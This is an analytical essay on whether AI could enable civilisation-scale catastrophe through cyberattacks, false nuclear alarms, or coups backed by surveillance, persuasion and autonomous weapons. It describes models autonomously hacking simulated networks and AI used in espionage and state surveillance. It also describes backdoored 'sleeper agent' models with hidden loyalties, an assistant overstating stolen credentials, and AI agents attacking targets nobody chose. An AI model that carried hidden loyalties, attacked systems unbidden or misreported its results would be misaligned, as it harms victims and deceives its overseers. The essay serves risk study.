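On 23 December 2015, intruders who had spent months inside the networks of three regional electricity companies began switching off substations remotely. About 225,000 customers lost power. The intruders also erased computers and flooded a call centre with calls so that customers couldn't report the blackout. Crews drove to the substations and switched the power back on by hand, which took between one and six hours. The companies' control systems took much longer to recover, and staff had to run some equipment manually for months.

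A year later, malicious software switched off a transmission station near Kyiv and cut about a fifth of the city's electricity supply. Engineers restored power in a little over an hour. Security researchers later concluded that the attackers, a skilled state team with plenty of time, had probably also tried to damage equipment physically so that the outage would outlast a quick repair, but had failed.

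The NotPetya malware, released in June 2017, did far more economic damage. The attackers hid it in an update to a Ukrainian accounting program, and it spread by itself between computers, making their data unrecoverable. It disrupted Ukrainian banks, hospitals, airports and government offices, then reached multinational companies with offices in the country. The shipping company Maersk spent ten days reinstalling about 45,000 computers and 4,000 servers, handled much of its business by hand in the meantime, and lost up to $300 million. The White House put the worldwide damage at about $10 billion.

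NotPetya's cost was a tenth of the $100 billion threshold in the survey of AI experts. Bostrom's economic threshold is much higher. World output in 2017 was about $80 trillion, so losing half of it for one year would have cost about 4,000 times as much as NotPetya, and Bostrom's threshold requires such a loss to last more than a decade.

These cases may understate what a determined attacker could do, since governments have reasons to hold back their best methods in peacetime. But from October 2022, Russian missiles and drones did far more damage to Ukraine than hacking had. They destroyed a large part of its generating capacity and left millions of people without power in winter, yet the Ukrainian state continued to function and fight. It is very hard to cause physical destruction on that scale with software.

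### What AI models can do in tests

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, simulated computer networks built for practice attacks. One range, "The Last Ones", represents a small, weakly defended company. Taking it over requires 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the range. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model.

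Mythos Preview at first failed on a second range, "Cooling Tower", which Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. It got stuck in the range's ordinary office network, so the failure is little evidence of how well it can attack industrial equipment. A later version of the model completed the range.

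AISI then built a harder test, a range called "Zero Energy" that represents a company doing sensitive research and has much stronger security. The designers did not deliberately leave a way in for a model to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models still solved it in every completed run. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the number of runs.

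| Range | Model | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

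The cost of a successful run was low and falling. GPT-6 Astra typically needed 42.6 hours and $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra needed 15.4 hours and $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Given only a goal, the models formed hypotheses about the network, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools, behaviour AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges.

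The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and a setup error let them start with more access to the network than the researchers intended. The range's computers had automatic protection, but nobody was watching for intruders or trying to remove them. One important Windows security feature was off for technical reasons. The network was also small and had no real users. But Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that, according to the deputy technology chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), many real company networks may be less secure than this one.

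### How fast the models are improving

AISI also estimates how quickly models are improving at shorter hacking tasks. It measures each task by the time a human expert would need, then finds the length at which a model succeeds 80 per cent of the time. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in November 2025 AISI estimated this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it estimated that the length had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. The length would grow almost threefold in a year at the first rate and almost sixfold at the second. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did better than either trend predicted, though AISI couldn't tell whether this was a lasting acceleration.

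These estimates are rough because only six of the tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and AISI relied on experts' guesses of how long most tasks would take. It also limited how much text each model could process, which made results comparable but understated what the models could do. A separate study by the research firm Lyptus Research used a 50 per cent success rate and found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The two estimates of the speed of improvement are fairly close, but neither measures success against defenders who fight back.

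Companies' own assessments have changed too. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its safety rules. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that, with the right tools and access, a model at this level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Astra was the first model OpenAI placed at that level, and the company restricted access to the model's strongest cyber functions, as Axios reported.

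*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation by the security company Irregular, was somewhat more reassuring. It concluded that attackers could use the model to pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but it recorded no successful attack on a fully hardened target. This need not contradict AISI's result, because the two organisations used different targets. In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra scored 100 per cent on simulated network attacks but 52 per cent on evading detection, barely above the 51 per cent scored by its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Better detection may therefore remain useful even when an AI agent can get past other defences.

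Restricting the strongest models also gives defenders only limited time. AISI tested two leading open-weight models, which developers can't restrict after release, and found that they trailed the best closed models in hacking by less than the 6 to 10 months it had measured in 2025.

### What attackers have done with AI

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected an espionage campaign, which it named GTG-1002 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to attack about 30 technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Only some of the attacks succeeded, according to The Hacker News' *Automated Cyber Espionage Campaign* (2025).

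Humans chose the targets, set up the system that directed Claude, and approved important steps. Claude scouted the networks, looked for flaws, collected passwords and sorted stolen data. Anthropic estimates in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) that AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, with humans making perhaps four to six important decisions in each operation. Claude sometimes claimed to have passwords that didn't work, or presented public information as a secret discovery, so the attackers had to check its results. This account comes from Anthropic, which could see the group's conversations with Claude but not everything the group did elsewhere.

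In the breach of nine Mexican government agencies, the intruder likewise set the tasks and the models worked out the steps. The breach was a serious invasion of privacy, but stealing records is much easier than shutting down the services that depend on them.

By the summer of 2026, ready-made tools were doing more of the preparation for cyberattacks. Users of ARTEX, a free program, choose whom to attack, and an AI model carries out several stages of the break-in. According to an FBI alert reprinted in JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026), various attackers have used it since at least August against organisations in finance, government, energy, healthcare and other sectors. In some cases, they gained high-level access in less than three hours. Attacks on South Korean financial institutions exposed the personal information of about 67,000 people.

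The FBI says ARTEX lets people with minimal technical skill attack many targets at once. Its developer withdrew it in October 2026, but copies and modified versions continued to circulate, and researchers found more than 1,600 installations visible on the internet in early November. The FBI responded with a 90-day campaign involving all 55 of its field offices (Constantin, 2026, *FBI Countershift runs 90 days across all 55 field offices*).

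This evidence is newer than the University of Edinburgh study, which found that cybercriminals were gaining little from AI. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has also reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*. The attackers used known weaknesses and did only what ordinary hackers could already do, but AI made their attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent.

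After a cyberattack in late November, the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays British pensions and benefits, took its online services down as a precaution. Martin (2026) reports in *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says* that Prime Minister Andy Burnham called the attack AI-enabled but did not say what AI had done. Payments continued, so the attack is a modest example of how breaking into a system differs from stopping what it does for people. It is poor evidence about AI until investigators publish more.

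Anthropic has described many other suspicious users. An index of security reports lists 37 numbered groups under Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report, and one under its report on GTG-1002. The longer list may reflect better detection as well as more misuse, and it doesn't show how much harm the groups did. Attacks by AI agents on targets that no human chose, such as the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, raise the separate problem of misalignment.

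### Who gains more, attackers or defenders?

A model that can find flaws for an attacker can also find them for the company that wrote the software. Defenders have some advantages, since they can examine their own source code, test a program before releasing it and send one repair to millions of users. If AI finds most flaws before release, software could eventually become much safer.

However, a security update protects only the computers on which it is installed. NotPetya spread partly through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had fixed more than three months earlier. It could also use stolen passwords to spread to updated computers, so one computer without the fix could put others on its network at risk.

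A hypothetical example shows how speed affects the offence-defence balance. Suppose a company publishes a security patch, and half of the remaining users install it every 30 days. Attackers study the patch to find the flaw it fixes. If they need 30 days to turn that knowledge into an attack, half of the users are still exposed when the attack is ready. If AI cuts this to one day, about 98 per cent are exposed. But if defenders also speed up, so that half of the remaining users install the patch every day, the share falls back to 50 per cent.

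The NCSC tells organisations to deal with flaws within hours instead of days, but some can't. ITPro's *AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had* describes an NCSC report on the year to August 2026, which found that energy companies and other critical operators still depend on old systems that weren't designed to be connected to the internet. Some of this equipment is hard to update. The NCSC advises taking such systems offline if nobody can repair or monitor them properly, but operators may then have to run them by hand or pay to replace them.

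Most attacks still start in familiar ways. Among large organisations, 88 per cent of incidents began through one of four routes, including deceptive messages and misuse of genuine accounts. This is encouraging, because organisations already know how to protect themselves against much of what AI does for attackers. It also means that the present danger comes largely from security work they have put off for years. The NCSC blames "tech on the cheap" in *Cyber chief*.

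Governments expect attacks on infrastructure to get worse. The Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned about AI and cyberattacks in June 2026. In November the NCSC judged it highly likely that AI-powered malicious software would play a part in a ransom attack on British critical infrastructure by 2028, though it was forecasting a serious incident rather than a national collapse.

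States are the most capable of causing a long outage. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reports that the NCSC handled more than 200 incidents affecting British infrastructure and its suppliers in the year to May 2026, and linked about three-quarters of them to states. ITPro's *Hostile states behind three-quarters of UK critical infrastructure attacks* reports a warning from the NCSC's chief executive that adversaries were already establishing footholds in the technology behind essential services. A state might keep this access for years and use it only in a war. AI could help it maintain footholds in many more networks at once, making simultaneous failures easier to cause.

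However, the victim could retaliate, and an attack on shared software might spread back to the attacker's own country, as NotPetya did when it damaged Russian companies. These risks would not deter an apocalyptic group, but such a group would probably lack a state's detailed knowledge of each power grid and control system. AI tools that supplied this knowledge would therefore be more alarming than tools that only broke into office networks faster.

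### How many people would a long outage kill?

Hurricane Maria gives some idea of what happens when a modern society loses electricity for months. It destroyed most of Puerto Rico's power grid in September 2017, and the last customers got power back about 11 months later. Researchers at George Washington University estimated that 2,975 more people died than expected over roughly the next five months, out of a population of about 3.3 million.

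The same death rate across the whole world would mean about 7 million deaths. That is well above the expert survey's threshold of one million, but less than 1 per cent of Bostrom's threshold of about 1.2 billion. The estimate may be too high, because some people in Puerto Rico died from the storm itself and not from the loss of power. But it may also be too low, because the island received food, fuel and engineers from outside, and a world without electricity would have no outside help. Cities would soon run short of clean water, and farming would suffer from a lack of fuel and fertiliser. If that lasted through several harvests, the death rate might rise far above Puerto Rico's.

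To cause a worldwide outage of that length, attackers would have to destroy equipment on every continent, or keep breaking into repaired systems for months while millions of people tried to stop them. Nothing in AISI's tests or the known cases of misuse comes close to an attack on this scale. So although cyberattacks alone could conceivably devastate civilization, they are very unlikely to do so with anything like present technology.

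Extinction is even less plausible, because a cyberattack would have to set off something much more lethal to cause it. Malicious software can't infect people, and survivors could disconnect computers, rebuild simple machines and farm by hand. Roughly 700 million people live without electricity today, and many of them grow much of their own food.

### From cyberattack to nuclear war

The most obvious way a cyberattack could bring down a society is by starting a nuclear war. Climate scientists have estimated that smoke from a full-scale war between the United States and Russia could block enough sunlight to cause a famine that killed billions. An attacker might be able to start such a war without launching a missile, by convincing one government that another was about to strike or already had.

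False alarms have happened without any attacker. In November 1979 a training exercise accidentally appeared on American warning screens as a massive Soviet attack. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly, found no missiles and called off the alert within minutes. In September 1983 sunlight on clouds caused a Soviet satellite system to report the launch of five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because he thought a real first strike would involve far more missiles.

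These cases show that people can recognise a false alarm, but a deliberate deception might be harder to spot than an accident. Petrov doubted his alarm partly because it showed only five missiles, so an attacker who had studied the case would fake a larger attack. The attacker would also need to deceive several kinds of sensor at once, because satellites detect the heat of a launch and ground radars later track the missiles in flight. The false attack in 1979 was large enough to be credible, but satellites and radars detected no missiles.

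The main weakness of these checks is the lack of time for them. A missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States, and one from a nearby submarine may take less than half as long. After detection and checking, a leader might have only a few minutes to decide. Both countries keep some land-based missiles ready to launch quickly, because an incoming strike could destroy them. Submarines at sea ease the pressure to launch immediately, since they can still retaliate if a leader waits and the attack turns out to be real.

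An attacker who wanted to fire a nuclear weapon directly would face harder technical barriers. Nuclear command systems are largely separate from the public internet, weapons have locks that require codes, and several people must normally act together. An attacker might still get in through updates and equipment that staff bring in from outside, or with an insider's help. The models AISI tested attacked simulated company networks, often with no defenders present, so their success is weak evidence about their chances against a nuclear command system.

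Interfering with a government's ability to detect threats or communicate may be more dangerous than trying to fire its weapons. Suppose a country loses contact with its warning satellites during a crisis. Its leaders can't tell whether the cause is a fault, terrorists or the first stage of a nuclear attack. They may also fear that they will soon be unable to give orders. This is close to Bostrom's "safe first strike" problem, in which fear of losing the ability to retaliate makes striking first more attractive.

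Spying on a nuclear command system can make a state fear an attack, because a spy may need the same access as an intruder who plans to disable the system, and the victim can't easily tell them apart. Some satellites and communication links also serve both nuclear and conventional forces, which the physicist James Acton, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, calls "entanglement". A state that attacked such a satellite to win a conventional battle might appear to be preparing a nuclear strike. In 2018 the United States declared that it might consider using nuclear weapons in response to a major non-nuclear attack on its command or warning systems.

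AI could make such a crisis more likely by helping more actors break into the networks of militaries or their suppliers, and by producing convincing fake orders, recordings or news reports to support a false alarm. Kallenborn and Ackerman thought a plot to provoke nuclear war would need high tension between rivals, but an attacker could meet that condition by waiting for a crisis. It is harder to make leaders react as the attacker hopes. Leaders know that a mistaken launch would probably destroy their own country, and in past false alarms the people responsible chose to wait or check.

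In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This protects against a machine launching a strike by itself, but human leaders could still act on false information. They would need accurate warning systems and enough time to check any warning.

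## Could a small group use AI to seize power and keep it?

A small group could destroy a free society without killing many people, by taking power and making its rule impossible to end. AI makes this more plausible because it can do work that rulers have always needed other people to do. It already does some of the clerical and technical work of repression, but it can't yet replace the soldiers, police and officials who keep a government in power.

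A permanent tyranny over the whole world would be an existential catastrophe. A tyranny in a single country would do less lasting damage, because people elsewhere would remain free and might outlast it or help bring it down.

A president, a general or the head of an AI company may lawfully control powerful AI systems and then use them to escape legal limits on their power. The safeguards that AI companies use against terrorists and hackers would be little help, because that person might control the safeguards too.

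### Why rulers need other people

On 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Commanders later testified that he had ordered them to drag lawmakers out of the chamber. The soldiers largely held back, the lawmakers voted to end martial law, and Yoon lifted it about six hours after declaring it. In August 1991, the men who tried to overthrow Mikhail Gorbachev had tanks in central Moscow, but elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament and the coup collapsed within three days.

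This check doesn't always work. In 1989 a Chinese general refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing, and the government found other units that would go. But a ruler who depends on thousands of people has to worry about what they will refuse to do, and officials who are afraid to refuse openly can still work slowly or warn the victims.

The need for helpers also makes plots hard to hide. Suppose a plotter has to approach 20 people, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of reporting the plot. The chance that nobody reports it is only about 12 per cent. If AI did most of the work and the plotter had to approach only three people, the chance would be about 73 per cent.

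Workers also have power, because a government that depends on taxes needs people to work and pay them. A general strike can paralyse a country. It would have much less effect if machines produced most of the food, electricity and goods, and a ruler would then also have less reason to keep the population healthy and educated.

Wiblin's *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group to seize power* (2025), an interview with one of the main researchers on the subject, covers three routes. Plotters might turn an existing army's AI systems against the government, a private group might build its own army of machines, or an elected leader might use AI to dismantle courts, parliaments and other limits on their power. The last route has the clearest precedent from before AI, since Hitler became chancellor lawfully in January 1933 and had made himself dictator by the following summer.

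### Loyalty, secrecy and exclusive access

The fullest account of the danger is *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought. They identify three risk factors: AI systems loyal to one leader, AI systems with hidden loyalties, and exclusive access to the most powerful systems.

AI systems could end up loyal to one leader without any conspiracy. Soldiers and civil servants generally owe their duty to a constitution and can refuse an illegal order. An AI system obeys whatever chain of command its designers give it. If a government replaced staff with systems that always followed the head of government, that person could later order a coup without having to persuade anyone.

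An AI system has a hidden loyalty if somebody has secretly built it to serve a particular person or group. A company's chief executive, a few of its engineers or a foreign spy might do this. The system would behave normally in tests, and an army might then install it in its weapons and command networks, where it would later act for that person or group. Since AI increasingly helps to build new AI, one compromised model might also pass the loyalty on to its successors.

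Experiments give some support to this fear. Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic, in *Sleeper Agents* (2024), trained models to write safe code when told that the year was 2023 and to insert flaws when told that it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behavior. But when Marks and colleagues, in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), gave four teams a model with a concealed aim, three of them found it. The fourth team had no access to the model's internal workings or its training data. It therefore seems possible to create a hidden loyalty, but also to find one, provided that somebody independent can look inside the system.

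The people who run an AI project at first have exclusive access to a new model. If the model were far better than any person at hacking, strategy and weapons design, a few insiders could use many copies of it against opponents who had nothing comparable. Measures against terrorists and criminals can make this problem worse. When OpenAI restricted the strongest cyber functions of GPT-6 Astra, it kept many potential attackers from using them, but it also concentrated access among fewer people.

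Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar write about AI that outperforms people at most work, including military work. Armies still depend heavily on human labour, so the argument is mainly a warning about what governments and companies might build. Tools for surveillance and persuasion already exist in some form, as do autonomous weapons, and a small group would want all three.

### Surveillance

Watching a whole population used to take an enormous staff. In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 full-time employees and at least 170,000 informers, or roughly one employee or informer for every 60 inhabitants. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) argues that AI greatly reduces the cost and labour of surveillance on this scale.

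Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report describes how one person in Mali, probably an independent consultant, used Claude as the main engineering workforce for Lakana 360, a system built for the state intelligence service. It covers about 25 million SIM cards on all three of the country's mobile networks and collects call records, text messages and voice calls. The system can also write a file on the user of any phone number. Malian law requires a court order for some of these records, but the consultant had the warrant requirement removed from that part of the system. The Standard's *China, Iran among countries that have used AI to aid spying* (2026) quotes Anthropic's conclusion that AI now serves "in place of an engineering workforce".

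The system runs on computers in Mali, using AI models stored there, so Anthropic could ban the consultant's account but could not switch the system off. A company that restricts its model can stop further work on such a project but cannot undo what the model has already helped build.

Anthropic linked 16 accounts to two units of Iran's paramilitary and domestic security services. One unit claimed to have profiled 6,388 Iranians in a single year, and used Claude to analyse 155,216 tweets and name 39 opposition and exile accounts. The other used Claude to build a browser extension, disguised as a tool for prayer times, that collected people's identities from social networks. Both units fed a central database that recorded each person's beliefs, criminal record and social media accounts.

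The Chinese cases are closer to ordinary office work. One operator used Claude to do the job of a team of analysts, writing files on Catholic cardinals, Taiwanese Presbyterians, Tibetan Buddhists and followers of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans. The files listed scandals and other facts that officials could use as leverage. A local state security bureau produced daily briefings on dissidents and wrote a manual so its staff could use AI in the same way. In another case, Claude refused a request but later gave the user guidance that named 10 private citizens as targets for police control. Anthropic admits its safeguards worked unevenly.

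This evidence comes from one company, which has only low or medium confidence in some of its judgements about who the users worked for. China's foreign ministry said it was not aware of the report. The governments were also spying on these communities long before they had AI. But the cases show that AI already saves labour in political surveillance, and Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) reasonably concludes that the barriers for governments are falling.

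AI may help a dictator most by picking out whom to investigate. Suppose 1 in 10,000 people in a country of 25 million is organising resistance, and a program correctly flags 99 per cent of organisers but wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else. It would flag nearly all of the 2,500 organisers, but also about 250,000 other people. The Stasi would have needed a huge number of analysts to examine so many cases, whereas AI could read every flagged person's messages in a second round. Even a program that kept making mistakes might suit a dictator, because people who fear being flagged tend to keep quiet.

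Surveillance can also help stop attackers, which makes it harder to ban outright. It has limits as a means of power, since someone still has to arrest the dissidents it identifies. In all of these cases, people had to read the results and act on them.

### Persuasion

A group that could change people's minds at will would hardly need force. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the most demanding test so far of whether AI persuades better than people do. The team, mostly from Oxford and Britain's AI Security Institute, ran four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations.

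In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a policy proposal for Britain on a scale from 0 to 100. They then exchanged text messages for about 14 minutes with an AI model or a human who was trying to persuade them, and rated the proposal again. They weren't told whether they were chatting with an AI or a human. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The table gives the average change in points compared with the control group.

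| Human persuaders | Number | Change they produced | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of an online panel | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Debaters who returned for coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The human debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics they thought they could argue best, prepared for weeks and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Before their second attempt, 43 of them practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place. In the first two experiments, no individual human persuader had an estimated effect higher than the average for AI.

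AI won mainly by supplying more information. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived within a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited AI to similar lengths and speeds, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its effect better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants were very poor at spotting false claims. A dishonest government or company could therefore use the same method as an honest one.

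The last experiment measured behaviour by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children after talking to AI or to professional fundraisers. Compared with the control group, AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the fundraisers by just under 7 pence.

These effects had faded when the researchers contacted the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after most of the political conversations. Among those who replied, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The researchers could no longer detect an effect from human persuaders, nor could they detect any effect on a new decision about donating. Repeated conversations might keep an opinion in place, but nobody has tested this yet.

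The study's participants were also paid to read the messages, which made them much easier to persuade than voters, whose attention political campaigns struggle to hold for 14 minutes. The study did not measure votes, include face-to-face conversations, or test persuaders whom people already knew and trusted. It is good evidence that AI can be more persuasive than skilled strangers in written argument, but poor evidence that AI could win over an unwilling country.

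Hackenburg and colleagues suggest two ways in which persuasive AI could concentrate power. Rich campaigns and governments could afford more of it, or the companies that make it could decide which positions it can be used to argue for. The second would remain a problem even if every user had equal access. But cheap AI could also help small charities and activists compete with rich opponents. Persuasive AI would probably help a would-be ruler most after rivals had lost access to it, so it may be more useful for keeping power than for taking it.

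### Autonomous weapons

Once someone activates it, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks a target without a person approving the particular strike. One example, the Israeli Harpy, dates from around 1990. It flies over an area, detects enemy radar and dives onto it. Finding a radar by its signals is much easier than telling a soldier from a civilian.

The Straits Times' *Weapons, spying and cyber operations* describes how both sides in Ukraine use small attack drones on a vast scale. A pilot usually steers each one by video. Once the pilot has chosen a target, some drones can follow it by themselves for the last part of the flight, so they can still hit it if jamming cuts the radio link.

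Governments and large arms companies are no longer the only ones developing software that lets weapons act more independently. Anthropic reported that freelancers, probably based in Russia, had used Claude to develop software for a swarm, a group of drones that coordinate with one another. According to The Tribune's *Spying, bioweapons, surveillance* (2026), the system could choose targets, including people, and detonate without human approval. These reported capabilities don't show that the swarm would work in battle. A group in Yemen used Claude in place of engineers to write guidance software for a rocket, but the rocket's test flight appears to have failed.

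The computer scientist Stuart Russell has long argued that autonomous weapons could become weapons of mass destruction. A million piloted drones would need a million pilots, who would be hard to recruit and might refuse to massacre civilians. If the drones are autonomous, the number of people an attacker can kill depends mainly on how many drones the attacker can obtain.

That number is still a serious obstacle. If one drone in three killed somebody, killing a million people would take three million drones. Ukraine's wartime industry made about two million in 2024, by its government's count. Reaching Bostrom's threshold of about 1.2 billion deaths would take more than three billion. Drones don't copy themselves as pathogens do, and a private group could hardly buy, store and launch millions of them without anybody noticing. Swarms could let such a group carry out a massacre, but destroying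 a society would probably take a state's factories or control of a state's arsenal.

Taking power requires much less killing. A coup may succeed if the plotters hold a few buildings in the capital and frighten everyone else into staying at home. Several thousand AI weapons might be enough to keep crowds off the streets. They take away the soldier's choice about whether to fire, but they won't replace an army until much later. Present drones can't search a ministry, guard prisoners or run a railway. People also have to charge, load and repair them, and those people can still refuse.

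### How totalitarian regimes have ended

A group that seizes power may still lose it. Totalitarian governments, which try to control almost every part of their subjects' lives, have mostly been short-lived. *The totalitarian threat* (Caplan, 2008), a chapter by the George Mason University economist Bryan Caplan, is the best-known argument that such a regime could one day last.

A passage reproduced by Econlib (2005) discusses how several totalitarian regimes ended. Hitler promised a thousand-year Reich, but foreign armies destroyed it in its thirteenth year. Mao Zedong's death allowed Deng Xiaoping to return people to relatively normal lives and begin moving China towards a market economy. If something about totalitarianism always makes it fail quickly, it is not much of a threat to humanity's long-term future. But if these regimes merely had bad luck, a later one might learn from their mistakes.

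Caplan thinks a regime's survival depends mainly on succession, because it can outlive its founder only if the next leaders still believe in it. To keep up with foreign rivals, however, it has to let future leaders learn about the outside world, and what they learn may destroy their faith. The Soviet Union fits this account reasonably well, since Gorbachev rose through the Communist Party and then began the reforms that led to the country's fall. A world government would have no rivals, so it could isolate its future leaders completely.

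North Korea suggests that such regimes don't have to fail. The Kim family has ruled since 1948 with little help from AI, and has passed power from father to son twice, even though neighboring South Korea is free and much richer.

### Which endings could AI prevent?

Clare (2024), in *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, argues that AI could remove each of the main limits on totalitarian regimes: foreign competition, resistance at home and the problem of succession. Each would require a different method, and none is certain to work.

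| How a regime ends | Example | How AI might prevent it | What could still go wrong for the regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military defeat | Nazi Germany in 1945 | A decisive lead in weapons | Rivals may have nuclear weapons or catch up |
| Succession | China after Mao's death in 1976 | A system that keeps enforcing a dead leader's aims | Heirs may fight over who can change its instructions |
| Reform from above | The Soviet Union in the late 1980s | Early detection of officials who have doubts | The leader may have doubts too |
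| Revolt | Romania in 1989 | Constant surveillance and weapons that always obey | The machines may fail, or their operators may change sides |

Of the ways a regime can end, AI seems most likely to prevent revolt, because surveillance already works and much of it can be automated. In Romania, the revolt succeeded because the army changed sides, which an army of machines might not do. AI would have a harder time preventing reform, because it can't stop a leader from doubting the regime, even if it can identify other doubters for the leader.

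A ruler could try to solve the problem of succession by having an AI system keep enforcing the regime's ideology after the ruler's death. This is the most speculative of the four ideas. The ruler would have to trust a system that nobody could safely correct, and the system would have to apply old instructions to circumstances its designers never imagined. If heirs could change the instructions, the regime would again depend on what they believed.

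Suppose defeat, reform and revolt each have an independent 1 per cent chance of ending a regime in any year. The regime then has an even chance of ending within about 23 years. If AI removed two of these dangers completely, that period would grow to about 69 years, which is a long time to live under a regime, though short by historical standards. To give the regime an even chance of lasting a thousand years, AI would have to prevent nearly every kind of ending, keeping the total risk below about 0.07 per cent a year.

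Caplan estimated a 5 per cent chance that a world totalitarian government will arise in the next thousand years and last for a thousand or more, according to Econlib (2008). Clare estimated a less than 1 per cent chance of stable totalitarianism in an article published by 80,000 Hours, which describes the calculation as highly simplified. Neither estimate is based on comparable past events, because no regime has ever ruled the world. Caplan also wrote before modern AI existed, so his estimate does not show how much AI has changed the danger.

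### Wouldn't rivals have AI too?

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) objects that a concentration of power is not by itself a catastrophe. Anyone who predicts permanent tyranny must also explain why courts, elections, rival institutions and other means of correction would all fail. Several companies and countries have advanced AI, which is one reason to expect that they wouldn't all fail. The open-weight models that the AI Security Institute tested were less than a year behind the best closed ones at hacking, so no developer seems to have a commanding lead in hacking.

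The advantage a lead gives depends on how fast AI progresses. If capability doubles every six months, a group six months ahead has systems twice as capable as its rivals'. If AI began to automate its own development and the doubling time fell to one month, the same lead would make the group's systems 64 times as capable. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that a state with a decisive advantage from superintelligence could replace today's system of independent countries with a hierarchy under its control. The argument for a worldwide takeover therefore depends largely on whether progress speeds up enough to make a small lead decisive.

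Foreign rivals would do much less to protect a country's own citizens. Other governments have left the Kim family in power in North Korea for decades, partly because a war to remove it would be so destructive. If a president used AI to take over a democracy, neighbouring countries' AI might keep that president from invading them without helping the people inside. Competing institutions within the country would protect those people more, such as courts and a parliament with their own AI systems outside the president's control.

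### Do governments move too slowly?

Armies and ministries take years to buy new equipment, test it and retrain their staff. Plotters who needed a fully automated army would probably have to wait a long time, and legislators, auditors and journalists could see the preparations.

This is a strong objection to the idea of a sudden coup by machines in the next few years, but a weaker one to the idea of AI surveillance, which doesn't require a new army. The Malian consultant and the Chinese security bureau used a commercial product, and the bureau wrote its own instructions for staff. An AI company can also adopt a new model internally much faster than a government can.

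Slow change may even help a ruler, because each step can have a reasonable purpose, such as saving money or keeping up with a foreign army. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) warns that AI used in an emergency could give a state temporary dominance that becomes permanent authority if nothing forces the state to give it up. Something similar happened without AI in Germany, where an emergency decree issued after the parliament fire of February 1933 suspended basic freedoms and stayed in force until the Nazi regime fell in 1945.

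### Altman's warning to the Security Council

On 23 September 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, warned the United Nations Security Council of this danger. He named excessive concentration of power as the second major risk of rapid AI progress, after loss of human control, according to Mediafax's *Sam Altman avertizează la ONU asupra riscurilor AI*. Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control* reports that he said no person, company or country should be able to use the most powerful models to "impose their worldview on everyone else".

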